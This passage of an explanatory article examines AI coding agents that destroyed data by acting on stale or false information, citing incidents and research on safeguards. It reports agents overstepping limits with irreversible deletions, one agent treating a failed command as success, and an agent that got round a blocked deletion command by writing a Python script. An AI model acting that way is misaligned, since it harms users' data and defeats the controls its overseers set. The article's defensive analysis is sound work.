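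In other incidents, the agent's information was wrong from the start. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a user's report from July 2025 about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent's command to create a folder failed, but the agent tried to move files into it anyway. Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, which would explain why each move overwrote the previous file until only one was left.

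A year later, OpenAI looked into reports that Codex had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux explains that this usually happened when the model tried to make `$HOME`, the name for the user's personal folder, refer to a temporary folder and deleted the personal folder by mistake.

| Incident | False assumption | Was it ever true? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | The wiki's advice still applied | Presumably |
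| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | The state file listed only duplicates | Yes, until the agent unpacked the archive |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | The new folder existed | No |
| Codex, 2026 | `$HOME` referred to a temporary folder | Apparently not |

Only the first two cases involve outdated information. Updating an index or a memory wouldn't have helped in the other two, but checking the actual folder just before moving or deleting anything would have.

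It is unclear how many incidents stale information causes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 199 incidents in which an agent's own action did harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and having authority that nobody checked (21). The researchers classified the DataTalks.Club incident as a wrong target. They had no category for stale information, and an agent can also act on the wrong target because it misread a path or received an unclear request.

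### Old versions, withdrawn permissions and abandoned names

Stale information can also create security problems that go unnoticed for months. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compares how agents and people choose versions of the libraries a project uses. Of the versions agents chose, 2.46% had a security flaw that was already public, compared with 1.64% of those people chose. The agents' flawed versions were also harder to repair, with 36.8% needing an upgrade to a new major version, compared with 12.9% of people's. Such an upgrade often means changing the code that uses the library.

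One would expect this if models recommend versions that were current when their training data was collected. But the figures don't show why agents chose those versions, and the agents may have worked on different kinds of projects. A version can also become unsafe while the project stays the same. If the clinic's instruction file names a library version and somebody later finds a flaw in it, comparing the file with the code won't reveal the problem, because the flaw is recorded in a separate public list.

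Permissions can change while an agent is planning. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting stored files or giving someone access to a system. They changed the system after the agent had read it, then let the agent's proposal go ahead under various checks. When the final check covered everything except whether policy still allowed the action, 8.3% of the proposals from models that always proposed an action had an unsafe result. With the complete check, none did. An approval can therefore go out of date like other stored information, and *Approved Too Late* (2026) makes the same point about systems in which one model approves another's actions.

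Package names and web addresses can also change owners. If a project renames its package or stops paying for its web address, a stranger can register the old name. An agent following an instruction file that still lists the old name would then be directed to the stranger's code. A checker that only tests whether the name exists won't flag it, and the installation may succeed.

Wang and colleagues measured a related risk by rebuilding real incidents offline and running five current models on them. In the 13 reconstructions where a tool or package was malicious or had changed after approval, agents caused the reported harm in 49% to 73% of runs, depending on the model. These cases combine outdated approvals with components that were malicious from the start, so the figures don't give a separate rate for either. In some reconstructions, the researchers also tested defences from the original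 reports, including approving a tool by its content hash so that a changed tool needs a new approval.

### Whether permissions and review are the real cause

Some people would say that outdated information is a distraction from the problem of system design. People have always worked with old documents, and a well-designed system doesn't let one wrong command destroy everything. Amazon takes roughly this position about the wiki incident. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev similarly blames a process that let the agent reach the live database at all. The two incidents that weren't caused by outdated information support this view, since most of the Codex deletions happened with full access and without a sandbox or automatic review.

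The experiments show that information can affect whether agents act unsafely even when their permissions stay the same. In Peng and colleagues' test, agents had the same tools and tasks throughout, but changing one record raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 42.7%. Requiring approval brought the rate back to zero without correcting the record. Since either a correct record or an approval requirement was enough to prevent the unsafe actions, a team does better to focus on whichever it can put in place most reliably than to look for a single cause.

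Removing access that an agent doesn't need is the better choice. It works whether a mistake comes from a stale note, a misread path or something else, so nobody has to predict which note will go wrong. Blocking particular commands is weaker. Grigorev describes a post about an agent that was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing.

Some tasks, though, require permissions that can also cause harm. Amazon's engineers, for example, need to be able to change Amazon's website. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete resources from an account that also held the live system. Separate accounts would have prevented the accident, but within that one account, the agent could tell which resources to delete only if it had correct information about which were duplicates.

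Review also depends on what the reviewer knows. In Wang and colleagues' reconstructions, agents caused no harm when a user had to confirm their actions, but that user was simulated and approved only what the task had asked for. Grigorev, an experienced engineer who teaches Terraform, approved `terraform destroy` while relying on the same outdated information as the agent. His experience didn't prevent the mistake because the command was reasonable for the list he thought it would use.

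Reviewers may also not look closely. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer said that some colleagues had stopped reviewing code altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files and found that neither users nor agents could reliably tell what a tool call would do to the files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project.

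Blocking an action also leaves the wrong record in place for the next session. Peng and colleagues ran sequences of four tasks in which only the agent's memory carried over. Agents completed 2.1% of the later tasks correctly with a safeguard that decides whether to run, question or refuse each action. They completed 92.7% when StateWise corrected the record during the first task. Limited permissions can keep the clinic's bookings safe, but each new agent will still propose to delete them until somebody corrects the note.

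### A fresh read before an irreversible step

Telling an agent to recheck its information before acting is the simplest safeguard, but it doesn't reliably prevent unsafe actions. Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks with wrong records. The agents, which chose what to inspect, refreshed their information in 105 tasks but still took unsafe actions in 15.3% of all tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their tasks, reports that agents also tend to act before reading the code they depend on.

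StateWise makes the check compulsory for the records an action depends on. To find them, it removes or changes one saved record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record. StateWise then checks the record against the current system with a read-only command, or asks the developer if the record concerns somebody's intentions. It saves any correction, and the agent makes a new plan.

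No unsafe action occurred with StateWise in any of the main tests. The conditions were favourable because each task had only one defective record, the developers' answers were simulated, and the researchers had supplied a way to check each kind of fact. For StateWise to check the clinic's note, somebody would have to write a query that counts real patients in Madrid.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, models' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating safe proposals from unsafe ones, so waiting for the agent to express doubt is not a reliable safeguard.

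Even a fresh read can be out of date by the time the agent acts. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write that followed, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, exactly as many as with no check. The solution is to put the condition into the action itself. If the clinic marks its test bookings, the agent can run this:

```sql
DELETE FROM bookings
WHERE clinic = 'Madrid' AND is_test;
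```

The database now tests every row at the moment of deletion, so real bookings survive even if the note is wrong.

The choice of condition matters. Zheng and colleagues compared three rules on changes that didn't affect the safety of the action, such as a new entry in an audit log:

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Share of all trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|
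| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The version of the item is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three stopped every unsafe write that their rules were designed to catch. But the third rule depends on somebody listing the facts, and it missed all five hazards that the researchers had left off the list. For example, the clinic's condition would protect real patients but still allow the agent to delete test bookings that a colleague was using for a demonstration that afternoon.

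For the rule about versions, the harness itself should also record the version number. When the rule relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen.

### Previews and stopping

A preview lists what an action would do before it runs. Software generates the list from the current system, so the list doesn't repeat mistakes in a note or in the reviewer's memory. Grigorev's first sign of trouble was a Terraform preview that listed about a hundred new resources instead of the expected five or six. But Claude Code was running with its permission checks switched off and had already begun creating them. A similar list before `terraform destroy` would have included the course database by name.

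A preview is most useful when it gives numbers that a person can compare with what they expected. "Delete Madrid's test data" sounds harmless, while "Delete 4,312 bookings, 1,870 of them for future dates" would make most people stop. The preview can also go out of date if approval takes an hour, so the software should check the list again just before acting and ask for new approval if it has changed.

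An agent should also stop when a step fails and later steps depend on it. The Gemini CLI accident happened because the agent treated a single failed command as a success. At DataTalks.Club, the agent had difficulty deleting individual resources, so it turned to a command with a much wider effect. It could instead have asked what was different about those resources.

Stopping an agent holds up its work, and does more harm if the safeguard itself relies on outdated information. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions that conflict with its record of the task. When the record is wrong, the gate blocks correct actions. A team could therefore require stops only for irreversible steps, and let agents try and retry everything else.

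### What reviewers need to see

Knowing how old the evidence was would have helped in some of these cases. Amazon's engineer might have hesitated if the AI tool had given the wiki page's date along with its advice. But age is only a hint, because Grigorev's mistaken understanding of the state file was probably less than an hour out of date. A reviewer also needs to know whether the source has changed since the evidence was taken from it, and when software last compared the two.

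A date alone may not be enough to change a decision. Wang and colleagues tested short notes added after each tool result, though on models rather than human reviewers. Warnings that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database, reduced harm for all five models. With these warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 2% of runs. Most of the harm remained when the note gave only the fact or restated a rule. With an unrelated note of the same length, agents did harm in 83% to 98% of runs. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) similarly found that an agent that answered without reasoning first could still act unsafely when the prompt included the correct state of a file.

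A useful approval request for the clinic would therefore state the note's age, the current facts and the consequence: "This plan relies on a note from March. Madrid opened in June and now has 1,870 future bookings. Deleting them would cancel real appointments." Software can fill in the dates and the count, but it can write the last sentence only if someone has identified the hazard in advance.

Since a team won't identify every hazard, it can also make more actions reversible. Grigorev had backups, but AWS deleted them along with the database, which Grigorev hadn't known would happen. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage, so that Terraform can find it when run from a new laptop. Grigorev also keeps backups in storage that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup as a new database and runs a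 query on it to check that the backup works.
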